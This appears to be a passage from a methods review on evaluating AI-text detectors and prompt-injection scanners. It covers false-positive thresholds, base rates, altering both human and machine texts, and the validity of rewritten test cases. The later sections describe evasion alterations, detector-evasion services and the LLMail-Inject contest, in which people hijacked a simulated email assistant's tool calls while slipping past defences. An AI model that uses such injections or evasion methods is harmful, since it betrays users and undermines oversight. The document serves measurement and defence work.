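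The size of Binoculars' loss is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.9 percentage points. All nine detectors fell, which is better evidence, although they all scored the same texts. When Shill and Nandi repeated the test on texts from DetectRL, Binoculars improved on both measures, and its detection rate rose from 73% to 78%. The result is therefore weak evidence about paraphrasing, but one clear reversal is enough to show that AUROC cannot replace detection at a low false-positive rate.

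AUROC is still useful when detectors' thresholds are not comparable. Shire and Kim (2026) use it in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection scanners, to compare how well scanners rank texts, but they warn that it does not describe performance under any particular decision rule. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li argue for reporting TPR at a stated FPR, and find that popular detectors, including Binoculars and RADAR, do poorly on this measure.

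### Setting the threshold

A TPR at 1% FPR is only as good as the threshold behind it, and evaluators find their thresholds in very different ways.

RAID searches for the threshold that gives each detector a 5% false-positive rate in each domain. The search starts at the average score of the human texts and moves the threshold up or down in steps. When it overshoots the target, it halves the step and reverses direction. It stops once the false-positive rate is within 0.05 percentage points of 5%. If that hasn't happened after 50 steps, it uses the threshold that gave the closest rate below 5%.

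Some detectors cannot reach a low false-positive rate at any threshold. In the 2024 tests, Dugan and colleagues could not get ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, below 16.9%, so they marked its 65.5% detection rate with an asterisk. The lowest rates they reached were 0.88% for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.62% for Originality, which are low enough for a 5% target but not for 0.5%. These detectors probably give many human texts the same very high score, so any threshold flags either all of those texts or none.

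RAID also searches for its thresholds using the same human texts on which it reports the false-positive rate. The 5% rate is therefore built in for those texts, and a new batch of human texts might give 3% or 8%. Because each domain has its own threshold, the results apply to an operator who already knows whether a text is a recipe or a news article.

Shill and Nandi split 1,440 human texts from RAID into two halves, set each detector's threshold at the score that only 1% of the first half exceed, and count errors on the second half. For Binoculars, the threshold flagged 6 of the 720 human texts in the second half (0.8%) and 531 of 720 machine texts (74%). Over all nine detectors, the false-positive rate on the second half was 1.1%, close to the 1% target. Each detector also had a single threshold for all eight domains, which is closer to how most people would use a detector.

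Developers who adjust the detector itself need a third set of texts. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) tested whether clipping, which limits how far any single token can lower the score, helps detectors withstand edits. They chose the clipping limits on one set of texts, fitted the thresholds on a second and measured the results on a third. Clipping changes the scale of the scores, so the original and clipped versions needed separate thresholds.

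When human passages replaced a fifth of each machine text at random locations, clipping raised Binoculars' detection rate from 58.8% to 85.7%. The target false-positive rate was 5%, and the achieved rates on the test texts averaged 4.48% for the original version and 4.82% for the clipped one. Reporting the achieved rates lets readers check whether a looser threshold explains the gain. The clipped version's threshold was slightly looser, but a third of a percentage point is unlikely to account for a gain of 27 points.

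According to Shill and Nandi, DetectRL instead chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) on the same texts it was evaluating, and chose it again for every condition. This hides changes in the false-positive rate. If an alteration makes human texts score higher, an operator's fixed threshold would wrongly flag more human writers. A refitted threshold moves up, so some of the added errors become missed machine texts instead of false positives, and the F1 score combines the two. No operator could refit the threshold this way, because it requires knowing which texts are machine-written.

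Choosing a threshold by maximizing Youden's J also doesn't limit the false-positive rate. Jabarian and Imas used this method for some of their results, with a separate threshold for each genre. Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels. The old GPT-2 classifier's threshold for news flagged 78% of the human-written articles.

Tuning for F1 causes a similar problem. Shire and Kim trained the same injection scanner five times, changing only the random seed, and chose the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set each time. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, yet F1 on ordinary test texts differed by only about 0.002 between runs. The scanner probably gave most validation texts a score close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes barely changed F1. But an unusual innocent text that scored 0.3 would count as an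 injection in three of the five versions and as harmless in the other two.

Shire and Kim ran scanners from other developers, including Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, at the default threshold of 0.5. A difference between one of these and a scanner tuned for F1 may come from the threshold alone, so they compare error rates only within each group. They set every threshold before their harder tests and did not change it, so the results show any rise in false positives.

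### Keeping related texts together

Using separate sets of texts only helps if the sets are independent. A benchmark for rewriting contains many versions of each source text. If an evaluator split these versions at random, nearly every text in the test set would have another version of the same source in the training or calibration set.

A classifier could then do well by recognising the content. The false-positive rate on the test set would also match the target more closely than it would for essays by new writers, because a threshold fitted on one copy of an essay gives almost the same result on a barely changed second copy.

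To avoid this, Shire and Kim first assign every paraphrase and disguised version of a source to the same set. Li and colleagues likewise keep each human text together with all its corresponding machine texts.

The same relationships affect how certain a result is. RAID's hidden test set has 672,000 texts, but all derive from 1,600 human documents, or 420 texts per document. If a detector misjudges one unusual poem, it may well misjudge all twelve versions. A confidence interval that treated the 672,000 texts as independent would be far too narrow.

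Many evaluators get their intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own texts, with repeats allowed, recompute the result, and repeat this a thousand times or more to see how much the result varies. Li and colleagues draw whole groups of related texts, which accounts for the dependence between them, but they keep the threshold fixed. Shill and Nandi refit the threshold in every round. Refitting matters at low false-positive rates because the threshold then depends on a few unusually machine-like human texts (about seven out of 720 at a 1% rate), and a different sample would contain different ones.

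### Base rates

The person reading a detector's flags needs to know how often a flagged text is a false positive. This depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of target texts among all the texts the detector scores.

Suppose that a tenth of 10,000 texts are machine-written. A detector with Binoculars' 74% TPR at 1% FPR would flag 740 of the 1,000 machine texts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 89% of the flagged texts would be machine-written. If only one text in a hundred were machine-written, the same detector at the same threshold would make 74 correct flags and 99 false ones, so most of the flagged texts would be human-written.

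The general formula, where *π* is the base rate, gives the share of flags that are correct, known as precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi \times \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \times \mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\times \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Prompt injections are likely to be much rarer than machine-written essays. If 10 of 10,000 tool descriptions are poisoned, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless descriptions and, at best, all 10 poisoned ones. At least ten of every eleven alarms are then false, and reviewers will soon learn to dismiss them. Reducing this to one false alarm per real detection would require a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about the same as the base rate of poisoned descriptions. At the roughly 7% rate of Shaikh and Montaruli's description scanner, there would be about 720 false alarms.

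Benchmarks rarely resemble this situation, because their makers want enough target texts to measure detection precisely. In Shire and Kim's main test set, 53% of the texts are injections. That proportion doesn't affect TPR or FPR, but it has a large effect on F1. A scanner that catches every injection and flags 1% of innocent texts would have an F1 of 0.995 on a test set that is half injections, but only 0.17 on the 10,000 tool descriptions. An F1 score from a balanced benchmark therefore gives almost no idea of how useful a scanner's alarms would be in practice.

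### How many innocent texts a low rate requires

A benchmark can only measure a low false-positive rate if it contains enough human-written texts. RAID has 200 human test documents per domain, so a rate of 5% is ten documents and 1% is two. A rate of 0.1% would be a fifth of a document, which is too small to measure within one domain.

False-positive rates estimated from counts this small are imprecise. If a detector with a fixed threshold flags 2 of 200 new human texts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even Shill and Nandi's 6 out of 720 gives an interval of 0.3% to 1.8%. At those rates, the detector would wrongly flag between 27 and 162 of the 9,000 people in the first example above.

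Zero errors are less reassuring than they look. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positive in *n* independent texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, a result that statisticians call the rule of three:

| Innocent texts, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
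| 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag three of 3,000 human-written texts on average, and it has only a 5% chance of flagging none. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, a developer therefore needs either a detector with a considerably lower rate or many more than 3,000 texts.

Some published claims go beyond what their samples can support. PVDetector's 1% limit rests on 100 harmless queries, so a single query determines the threshold. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram flagged none of their 1,992 human passages at a threshold of 0.5, which supports a false-positive rate below about 0.15% for text of that kind. The evidence for any one genre is much weaker. Pangram flagged none of the 192 résumés, for example, but its false-positive rate on résumés could still be as high as 1.6%.

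Jabarian and Imas also tested a limit of 0.01%. One false positive in their sample of 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, so a detector could meet the limit only by flagging no human-written passages. Three of the four detectors had a rate of 0.05%, five times the limit, although Jabarian and Imas write that the detectors largely complied. The results are useful for showing how each detector performs with at most one false positive, but they don't measure performance at 0.01%.

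Altered copies do not solve the problem, because twelve versions of each of 200 documents still count as only 200 documents for this purpose. Similarly, 2,400 essays by 50 students would be a poor substitute for essays by 2,400 students, because writers whose style resembles a machine's tend to write that way consistently.

### Choosing a false-positive rate

No calculation can settle how many false alarms are acceptable. Jabarian and Imas treat this as a policy decision, separate from the comparison of detectors. The person responsible sets a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate they will tolerate. Each detector's threshold is then set to keep it under the cap, and the detectors are compared by how many machine texts they miss. The cap gives the detectors a common standard, which their raw scores lack because a score of 0.8 from Pangram does not mean the same thing as 0.8 from GPTZero.

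The order of the detectors depends on the cap. The table gives the percentage of passages from Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, that each detector missed:

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Originality | 23.04 | 13.68 | 0.77 |
| GPTZero | 100.00 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 99.65 | 99.45 | 96.79 |

With false positives capped at 1%, GPTZero is clearly better than Originality. It is slightly worse at 5% and unusable at 0.5%. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that about 14 human passages share its top score with the machine texts. A threshold strict enough to exclude those passages would also exclude the machine texts. GPTZero's AUROC was at least 0.96 for every combination of genre and model in the study, but a buyer could not tell from those figures that the product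 is unusable at a 0.5% cap.

Jabarian and Imas fitted these thresholds on the same passages they were testing, so the rates on new text are likely to differ somewhat. The human passages also come from public datasets, which the detector companies may have used for training. The caps cover only machine text that nobody had rewritten. When they put the machine passages through StealthGPT, a commercial service meant to evade detection, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and model, and Pangram missed at most 5%. They give no matching false-positive rate for those figures, so the figures can't be added to the table above.

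They advise setting a strict cap on the false-positive rate where a false accusation does more harm than a missed machine text, and a looser one where the reverse is true. They recommend a strict cap in education because it protects innocent students and makes a detector less likely to flag an essay whose author only used a grammar checker. However, a strict cap also lets more machine-written essays through.

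A school whose students hand in 10,000 honest essays a year can expect 500 false flags at RAID's 5% false-positive rate, 100 at 1% and 10 at 0.1%. The 5% rate is useful for comparing detectors on a benchmark with 200 human texts per domain, but it is far too high for accusing anyone. Dugan and colleagues went further in 2024 and opposed any use of detectors for discipline or punishment. Detectors have improved since then, which weakens the objection, but even with only ten false flags a year, the school needs other evidence before it acts on one. At 5%, someone filtering machine text out of a large web collection loses one human text in twenty, which usually harms no one.

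Injection scanners need lower false-positive rates than most machine-text detectors, partly because false alarms add up over a task. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and a task involves 20 of them, about 18% of harmless tasks will have at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 2% will.

Researchers have been slow to adopt such limits when evaluating these scanners. Shire and Kim write that most evaluations report a single overall score, typically F1, on texts similar to the training data. They name PromptShield as an exception because its developers consider a very low false-positive rate necessary for deployment.

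## Applying the rewriting to innocent text as well

A threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human texts may flag many more once those texts are rewritten. Most robustness tests don't check this because they rewrite only the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human texts. A two-sided evaluation applies the same rewriting to both.

Altering only the machine texts in a test can make a detector's failure look like an improvement. Suppose a detector gives a high score to any text full of invisible characters. If only the machine texts contain them, the detector separates the two groups almost perfectly, and the attack seems to have helped it. In use, it would flag every text full of those characters, whoever wrote it. This may explain RAID's 99% detection rates for zero-width spaces, and RAID's altered human texts could be used to check that explanation. DetectRL includes a task with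 altered human texts but, as Shill and Nandi point out, compares them with unaltered machine texts, so it also alters only one side.

### Two versions of AUROC

Shill and Nandi compute AUROC both ways. *S* stands for a detector's scores, *H* for the human texts and *M* for the machine texts, and the subscript *a* marks texts after alteration *a*:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_1(a)=\mathrm{AUROC}\big(S(H),\,S(M_a)\big)$$

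$$\mathrm{AUROC}_2(a)=\mathrm{AUROC}\big(S(H_a),\,S(M_a)\big)$$

The one-sided version is the probability that an altered machine text scores higher than an unaltered human text. The two-sided version differs only in that the human text is altered in the same way.

The two can diverge because rewriting can also raise the scores of human texts. Consider a scale on which the average unaltered human text is at 0 and the average unaltered machine text is at 1. In one of Shill and Nandi's examples, zero-width spaces raised human texts by 2.3 and machine texts by 1.4, bringing their averages to 2.3 and 2.4. The altered machine texts are far above the unaltered human texts, so the one-sided AUROC is excellent, but they are hard to tell apart from the altered human texts.

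### Shill and Nandi's results

Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from each of RAID and DetectRL. They used DetectRL's source files because some of its prepared files contain labelling errors. They applied RAID's eleven alterations to the RAID documents, and six of DetectRL's own alterations plus RAID's zero-width spaces to the DetectRL documents. With nine detectors, this gives 99 pairs of detector and alteration on RAID and 63 on DetectRL.

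None of the nine detectors is a commercial product. Three are versions of Fast-DetectGPT that use different language models to measure probability. Another, log-likelihood, is an older method that averages the log-probabilities of a text's tokens. Each detector kept the same 1% threshold for every alteration within a collection.

In the one-sided comparison, AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 pairs, and 31 of those rises were statistically significant. In the two-sided comparison, no pair rose significantly, while 54 pairs on DetectRL and 39 on RAID fell significantly. A few pairs rose by about 0.01 or 0.02, such as log-likelihood on RAID texts with swapped digits (from 0.75 to 0.77), but differences that small could be chance.

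The table gives six of the RAID pairs. The last two columns are the shares of altered texts that score above the 1% threshold.

| Detector and alteration | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, zero-width spaces | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars, zero-width spaces | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
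| RADAR, zero-width spaces | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Lastde, look-alike characters | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 69% | 71% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-2), look-alike characters | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 61% | 70% |
| Binoculars, synonym swap | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 30% | 0% |

Log-likelihood flagged almost every text containing zero-width spaces, including all 1,440 human documents on DetectRL, so it appeared nearly perfect when only the machine texts contained them. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 rose from 0.72 to 0.96 when only the machine texts contained look-alike characters, but when the human texts contained them too, it flagged a larger share of human texts than of machine texts.

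RADAR failed in the opposite direction. It scored altered machine texts higher than 96% of unaltered human texts on average, but never above the threshold that only 1% of those human texts exceed. Its AUROC therefore rose even though it detected none of the altered machine texts at that threshold.

A detector that does better on ordinary text isn't necessarily safer. Shill and Nandi also ran Fast-DetectGPT with a pair of Falcon models, the default in its reference software. On unaltered text from RAID, this version had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for the version with GPT-Neo. However, it flagged 99.9% of human texts containing zero-width spaces, while the GPT-Neo version flagged 2%.

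The synonym row shows that two-sided AUROC can also mislead. Swapping in synonyms lowered the scores of both classes, so Binoculars looks less damaged when both have been altered (0.80) than when only the machine texts have (0.67). But few innocent writers replace a fifth of their words with synonyms. An operator would mostly be comparing altered machine texts with ordinary human ones, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure. The last two columns avoid the problem because they report each class separately at a fixed threshold. Shill and Nandi recommend publishing both rates.

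### What text cleaning restores

Software can reverse the worst of these alterations before the text reaches a detector. Shill and Nandi's cleaning program deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and converts the remaining characters to a standard form. They then scored the cleaned texts at the old thresholds.

Removing zero-width spaces restored every detector's detection rate on machine texts to its original level. It also cut Log-likelihood's false-positive rate on human texts that had contained these spaces from 98.5% to 1.0%. For texts with look-alike characters, cleaning returned detection on RAID to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector. Collapsing repeated spaces, as an extra step, brought detection of texts with added spaces back to between 90% and 100%. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*,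 2% of texts with look-alike characters still evaded a RoBERTa detector after a program mapped the characters back to Latin letters.

Cleaning that is too broad can increase false positives. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, lists 1,861 look-alikes for ordinary keyboard characters. On DetectRL, this list reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the table of 47. But it also turns a look-alike capital I into a small L, and it changed 15% of RAID's unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the small table. Four of the nine detectors then flagged more unaltered human texts than before. The small table caused no such increase, but it was matched to RAID's attack and would miss more substitutions if an attacker used other characters.

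Cleaning cannot restore replaced words. Shill and Nandi also tried a different defence, paraphrasing every text before scoring it, reasoning that an attacker can tune a text to get past a detector but can't control how someone else's paraphraser will reword it. They made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine documents and scored those instead of the originals. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser had overwritten much of the difference between human and machine text that the detector relies on.

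A benchmark therefore has to report whether it cleaned its texts. Otherwise, readers can't tell which of log-likelihood's false-positive rates, 98% or 1%, applies to the detector they would be using. How a detector uses the characters it removes also matters. Teja and colleagues' detector uses the difference between the raw and cleaned text as a clue, which may help it catch disguised machine text. But measuring how often it wrongly flags human documents that picked up odd characters by accident requires testing it on altered human texts.

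### Alterations that innocent writers make

The 98% figure doesn't predict how often innocent writers would be falsely accused, because RAID inserts invisible characters at every opportunity, which innocent writers don't do. Shill and Nandi say that such characters routinely get into human text, but they don't measure how often. Documents with only a few stray ones from a web page would probably be flagged less often. The one-sided gains still aren't evidence of better detection, since they came from detectors reacting to the characters and not to who wrote the text.

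Most of RAID's milder alterations rarely cause detectors to flag human writing as machine-generated. Misspellings, British spellings, missing articles, extra spaces, extra paragraph breaks, changed digits and stray capitals all left the false-positive rate at 2% or less for every detector.

Paraphrasing is the more realistic concern. When RAID's paraphraser reworded human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20%, at thresholds meant to flag 1%. RADAR flagged 3%, and log-likelihood flagged almost none. Binoculars' AUROC had risen when only the machine texts were paraphrased, but it fell from 0.85 to 0.81 when the human texts were paraphrased too.

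An operator's overall false-positive rate depends on how many innocent writers paraphrase. If 5% of them did, Fast-DetectGPT's rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. That is about twice the intended rate, and about half of the people wrongly flagged would be among the 5% who had used a paraphraser.

Translation may be a similar case. One of DetectRL's alterations translates a text into another language and back. With this alteration, RADAR's one-sided AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but RADAR then flagged 37% of the human texts and 43% of the machine ones. Someone who drafts in their first language and translates the result could face a similar risk, although this was not tested directly in the study.

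Length also affects detection, and everyone writes short texts sometimes. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the shortened human texts.

Human editing gives a cleaner test, because nobody disputes that the result is human-written. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native English writers with versions revised by professional editors at Wordvice, a company where one of the three authors works. They ran thirteen detectors at their usual settings. On documents from before ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions, while MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 16.7% and 7.6%. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different changes for the same period (up 5.4 points and down 13.0), but in the same directions.

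Binoculars flagged almost no documents in either version. Four detectors based on simple token statistics flagged nearly all of them, so their rates could hardly rise, and they would be useless at those thresholds. For the detectors in between, human editing could change the verdict in either direction, and Park and colleagues found that heavier editing generally came with larger changes in the score.

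### Human writing polished by a language model

The label is harder to settle when the editor is a language model, and people often use language models to edit. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change or comment on the user's own text.

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, took 300 human texts written before language models were widely used and had five models polish them to different degrees. They discarded polished texts whose meaning had changed too much, leaving about 14,700, and tested twelve detectors. GLTR's reported false-positive rate on the originals was 6.83%. It flagged 40.87% of the texts to which GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" changes, and 26.85% of those in which GPT-4o was told to change only 1% of the words.

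GLTR's rate of 6.83% on the original texts is probably too low. It would be 20.5 of the 300 human texts, but it is exactly 41 of the 600 human and machine texts used to set the thresholds. Several other detectors' rates also fit a total of 600 but not 300. If Saha and Feizi divided by the wrong total, GLTR's real rate on the originals was 13.7%, and light polishing tripled it instead of multiplying it by six.

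Saha and Feizi set the commercial detectors' thresholds to maximize accuracy, at 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero, which may make the detectors look worse than they would in use. At 0.01, Pangram flagged none of the original texts but 42.56% of the versions that Llama 2 had polished very lightly. With a higher threshold, it would presumably have flagged many fewer.

The thresholds don't explain why so many detectors responded to polishing but not to the amount of it. A large RoBERTa classifier flagged 47.69% of texts with minor polishing and 51.98% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.07% of texts polished under an instruction to change 1% of the words, and 9.59% when the instruction was to change 75%. A teacher who allowed proofreading but not rewriting could not enforce that rule with either detector.

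Later results for commercial detectors vary widely. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), language models polished human-written peer reviews under instructions to preserve the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, compared with 0% and 1% of the originals. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts refined by a language model, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%.

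Part of the gap probably comes from how much the models changed the text. Saha and colleagues discarded any polished review that had grown by more than a quarter, and found that looser instructions led models to add new content. Pangram labelled about 20% of the resulting reviews "AI". Saha and colleagues also counted only the label "AI" as a flag, although both products can return "mixed".

Whether a flag on a polished text is an error depends on the rule the detector is used to enforce. If a conference allows polishing, the 3.1% and 3.4% are false accusations. If it bans language models altogether, every polished review breaks the rule, and the errors are the reviews labelled "human" (74.7% for Pangram and 10.5% for GPTZero). Academics are divided too. In a survey reported in *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals*, 22% said that authors should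 disclose using ChatGPT to fix grammar, and 52% said so for rewriting. In PADBen, Zha and colleagues count a human sentence that a machine has paraphrased as machine text in the first task and as human text in the third.

Saha and colleagues also provide the most practical example of a failure that one-sided testing would hide. They ran reviews through Undetectable AI, a commercial service that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero still caught 86.7% of the fully machine-written reviews, down from 96.7%, which on its own would suggest a fairly robust detector. But its false-positive rate on human reviews that a model had polished rose from 3.0% to 65.6% after the same treatment. Pangram's rose only to 3.6%, but it caught just 44.6% of the machine-written reviews. Neither detector would work well for a conference that allowed polishing but not ghostwriting, and a conference that compared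 only detection rates would choose GPTZero.

One response is to label texts by their degree of AI involvement instead of giving a yes or no, as Saha and Feizi recommend. EditLens, which Thai and colleagues developed mainly at Pangram Labs, estimates how much a model has edited a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.039 separated purely human texts from all others with 93.8% accuracy, and a threshold of 0.960 separated fully generated texts from all others with 96.4% accuracy. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a similar score that rises with further AI editing and barely changes when one person edits another's writing, which would avoid the problem Park and colleagues found.

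Lightly edited text is still hard to tell from human text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple classifier with three categories mistook 31.9% of AI-edited texts for human writing and only 5.5% for fully generated text. A graded score lets operators set the threshold to match the rule they are enforcing, but no one can count errors on a benchmark until it specifies which rule its labels follow.

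## When a rewritten text is a valid test case

A rewritten text is a valid test case if it keeps what made the original worth detecting, reads acceptably to its audience and carries the right label. A rewrite can fail this test even when the benchmark's labels follow a clear rule. An essay meets the first condition if it still makes the same points, and a prompt injection meets it if the agent still does what the attacker wanted.

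Texts ruined by rewriting usually make a detector look weaker than it is, because each miss counts as an evasion even though the attacker gained nothing usable. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 100 rewritten essays, and 25 of those 40 no longer make sense. If the other 75 essays are sound, the real miss rate is 15 in 75, or 20%. Unreadable texts have the same effect when a teacher would reject them on sight. The bias reverses if the detector tends to flag garbled text, since it gets credit for catching something nobody would have used. Wrong labels mostly lower the scores of good detectors, because their correct verdicts count as errors.

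### Checking that prose keeps its meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that swap words for synonyms to fool text classifiers, such as those that label film reviews positive or negative. Both programs were supposed to preserve meaning. Human judges rated whether they did on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the averages were 3.28 and 2.70. In one review, "riveting" had become "baffling", so the classifier may well have been right to change its label from positive to negative.

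The swaps also introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. When Morris and colleagues added a grammar check to one of the programs and tightened its similarity limits until human judges accepted the results, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from invalid texts. Loose limits had also distorted the comparison between the two programs. When both had to meet the same standard, the one with the higher published success rate had the weaker search method.

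How the question to judges is worded matters too. Many earlier studies asked people how "similar" two texts were, but readers may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. Morris and colleagues recommend asking directly whether the change preserved the meaning.

Nobody can put that question to judges for every text in a collection the size of RAID, so evaluators often use embedding similarity. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings *u* and *v*:

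$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cheaper check is character overlap, which compares the three-character sequences in the two texts. Shill and Nandi measured both for 2,160 RAID documents per alteration:

| Alteration | Embedding similarity | Character overlap | Word positions changed | Texts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | 0.917 | 0.689 | 20.9% | 0% |
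| Paraphrase | 0.874 | 0.504 | 96.1% | 0% |
| Article deletion | 0.991 | 0.987 | 81.6% | 3% |
| Number swap | 0.997 | 0.979 | 1.1% | 47% |
| Misspelling | 0.994 | 0.991 | 1.0% | 22% |
| Zero-width spaces | – | 0.000 | – | – |

Character overlap is a poor measure of meaning. It is zero for texts with zero-width spaces, which look identical to the originals. Counting changed word positions is no better, because deleting one "the" shifts every later word, so they all count as changed.

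The similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.87 are weak evidence for Shill and Nandi's conclusion that synonym swaps keep the meaning better than paraphrasing does, though the conclusion may be true. A synonym swap leaves four-fifths of the words in place, which keeps the similarity high whether or not the new words fit. The score also barely falls when numbers are swapped. The number swap replaces digits at random, so it can change the quantities in a recipe or the result in a scientific abstract, yet its similarity is 0.997, or about 0.994 without the 47% of texts in which it changed nothing.

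A lost negation can be just as hard to detect. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to how embedding models learn the meaning of words from the words around them. A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that similarity mainly reflects topic. The last two papers propose ways to make embeddings more sensitive to negation, but with an ordinary model, a minimum similarity of 0.9 would let many contradictions through. That threshold can still remove texts that have drifted to another subject, before people read a sample of the rest.

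The unchanged texts in the last column are a different kind of invalid test. If 47% of the number-swapped texts are identical to their originals, a detector's average loss on that alteration is about half its loss on the texts that did change. This makes the detector look more robust than it is. Comparing each text with its source would identify the unchanged ones.

### Paraphrases that nobody would hand in

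Paraphrasers can also produce garbled text. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe a competition at PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks on authorship. They ran some machine-generated texts through DIPPER, the paraphraser that RAID and DetectRL also use. DIPPER often produced long strings of repeated spaces and punctuation, and sometimes what looked like random tokens. This happened with both versions of the model and at every setting they tried. They removed some of the repeated characters automatically and kept the texts in the test.

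DIPPER looked like the most effective of the seven disguises that Bevendorff and colleagues compared. The winning detector missed 42% of the texts paraphrased by DIPPER and was unaffected by the other six disguises. The researchers warn that the result should be "taken with a grain of salt" because the text quality was so poor. The miss rate for readable paraphrases could be much lower than 42%, but measuring it requires separating the readable texts from the rest.

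RAID's paraphrases seem better, given their average similarity of 0.87, but a minority could still be badly damaged. If 5% of them had a similarity of 0.2 and the rest 0.91, the average would still be 0.87. Shill and Nandi discarded only one paraphrase, which was just an ellipsis, and they noticed it because one of their detectors couldn't score it.

Readability ratings, from people or from a program such as a grammar checker, would catch most of the garbled texts. They would also pass a fluent paraphrase that reversed the original argument, so they can't replace a check on meaning. Morris and colleagues point out that what counts as acceptable also depends on the reader. A sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper. Imitating the writing of a seven-year-old was the second most effective disguise at PAN, but the resulting text, even if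 readable, is a poor test of a detector meant for university essays.

### Injections that still work

Whether a rewritten injection is a valid test case depends on what the agent does after reading it, not on how similar its wording is to the original. A rewrite may share no words with the original and still work, while one wrong character in the attacker's address can make it useless.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, report on a public contest in which people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. An entry succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences did not detect it, and the assistant called its email tool with the right arguments. These are the results of the contest's first phase, in which the assistant retrieved about 362,000 of 371,000 entries:

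| | Undetected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Emails retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Triggered the tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Fully correct tool call | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only 12% of the 24,400 emails that worked in full as attacks escaped detection. Counting every email as a valid attack would raise that share to half.

Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal, since 19% of the detected emails triggered the tool and only 4% of the undetected ones did. The true trade-off is probably smaller, because one of the five defences detects nothing and only marks untrusted text so that the model will ignore instructions in it. Emails sent against this defence presumably count as undetected, and the marking also makes them less likely to trigger the tool. Biswas's experiment is much smaller but gives cleaner evidence of a trade-off, because it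 compared the same injections before and after rewriting.

Whether an injection works also depends on the agent. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not taken part, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o and 22.8% against GPT-5. An evaluator who reuses an old collection on a new agent therefore has to check which injections still work.

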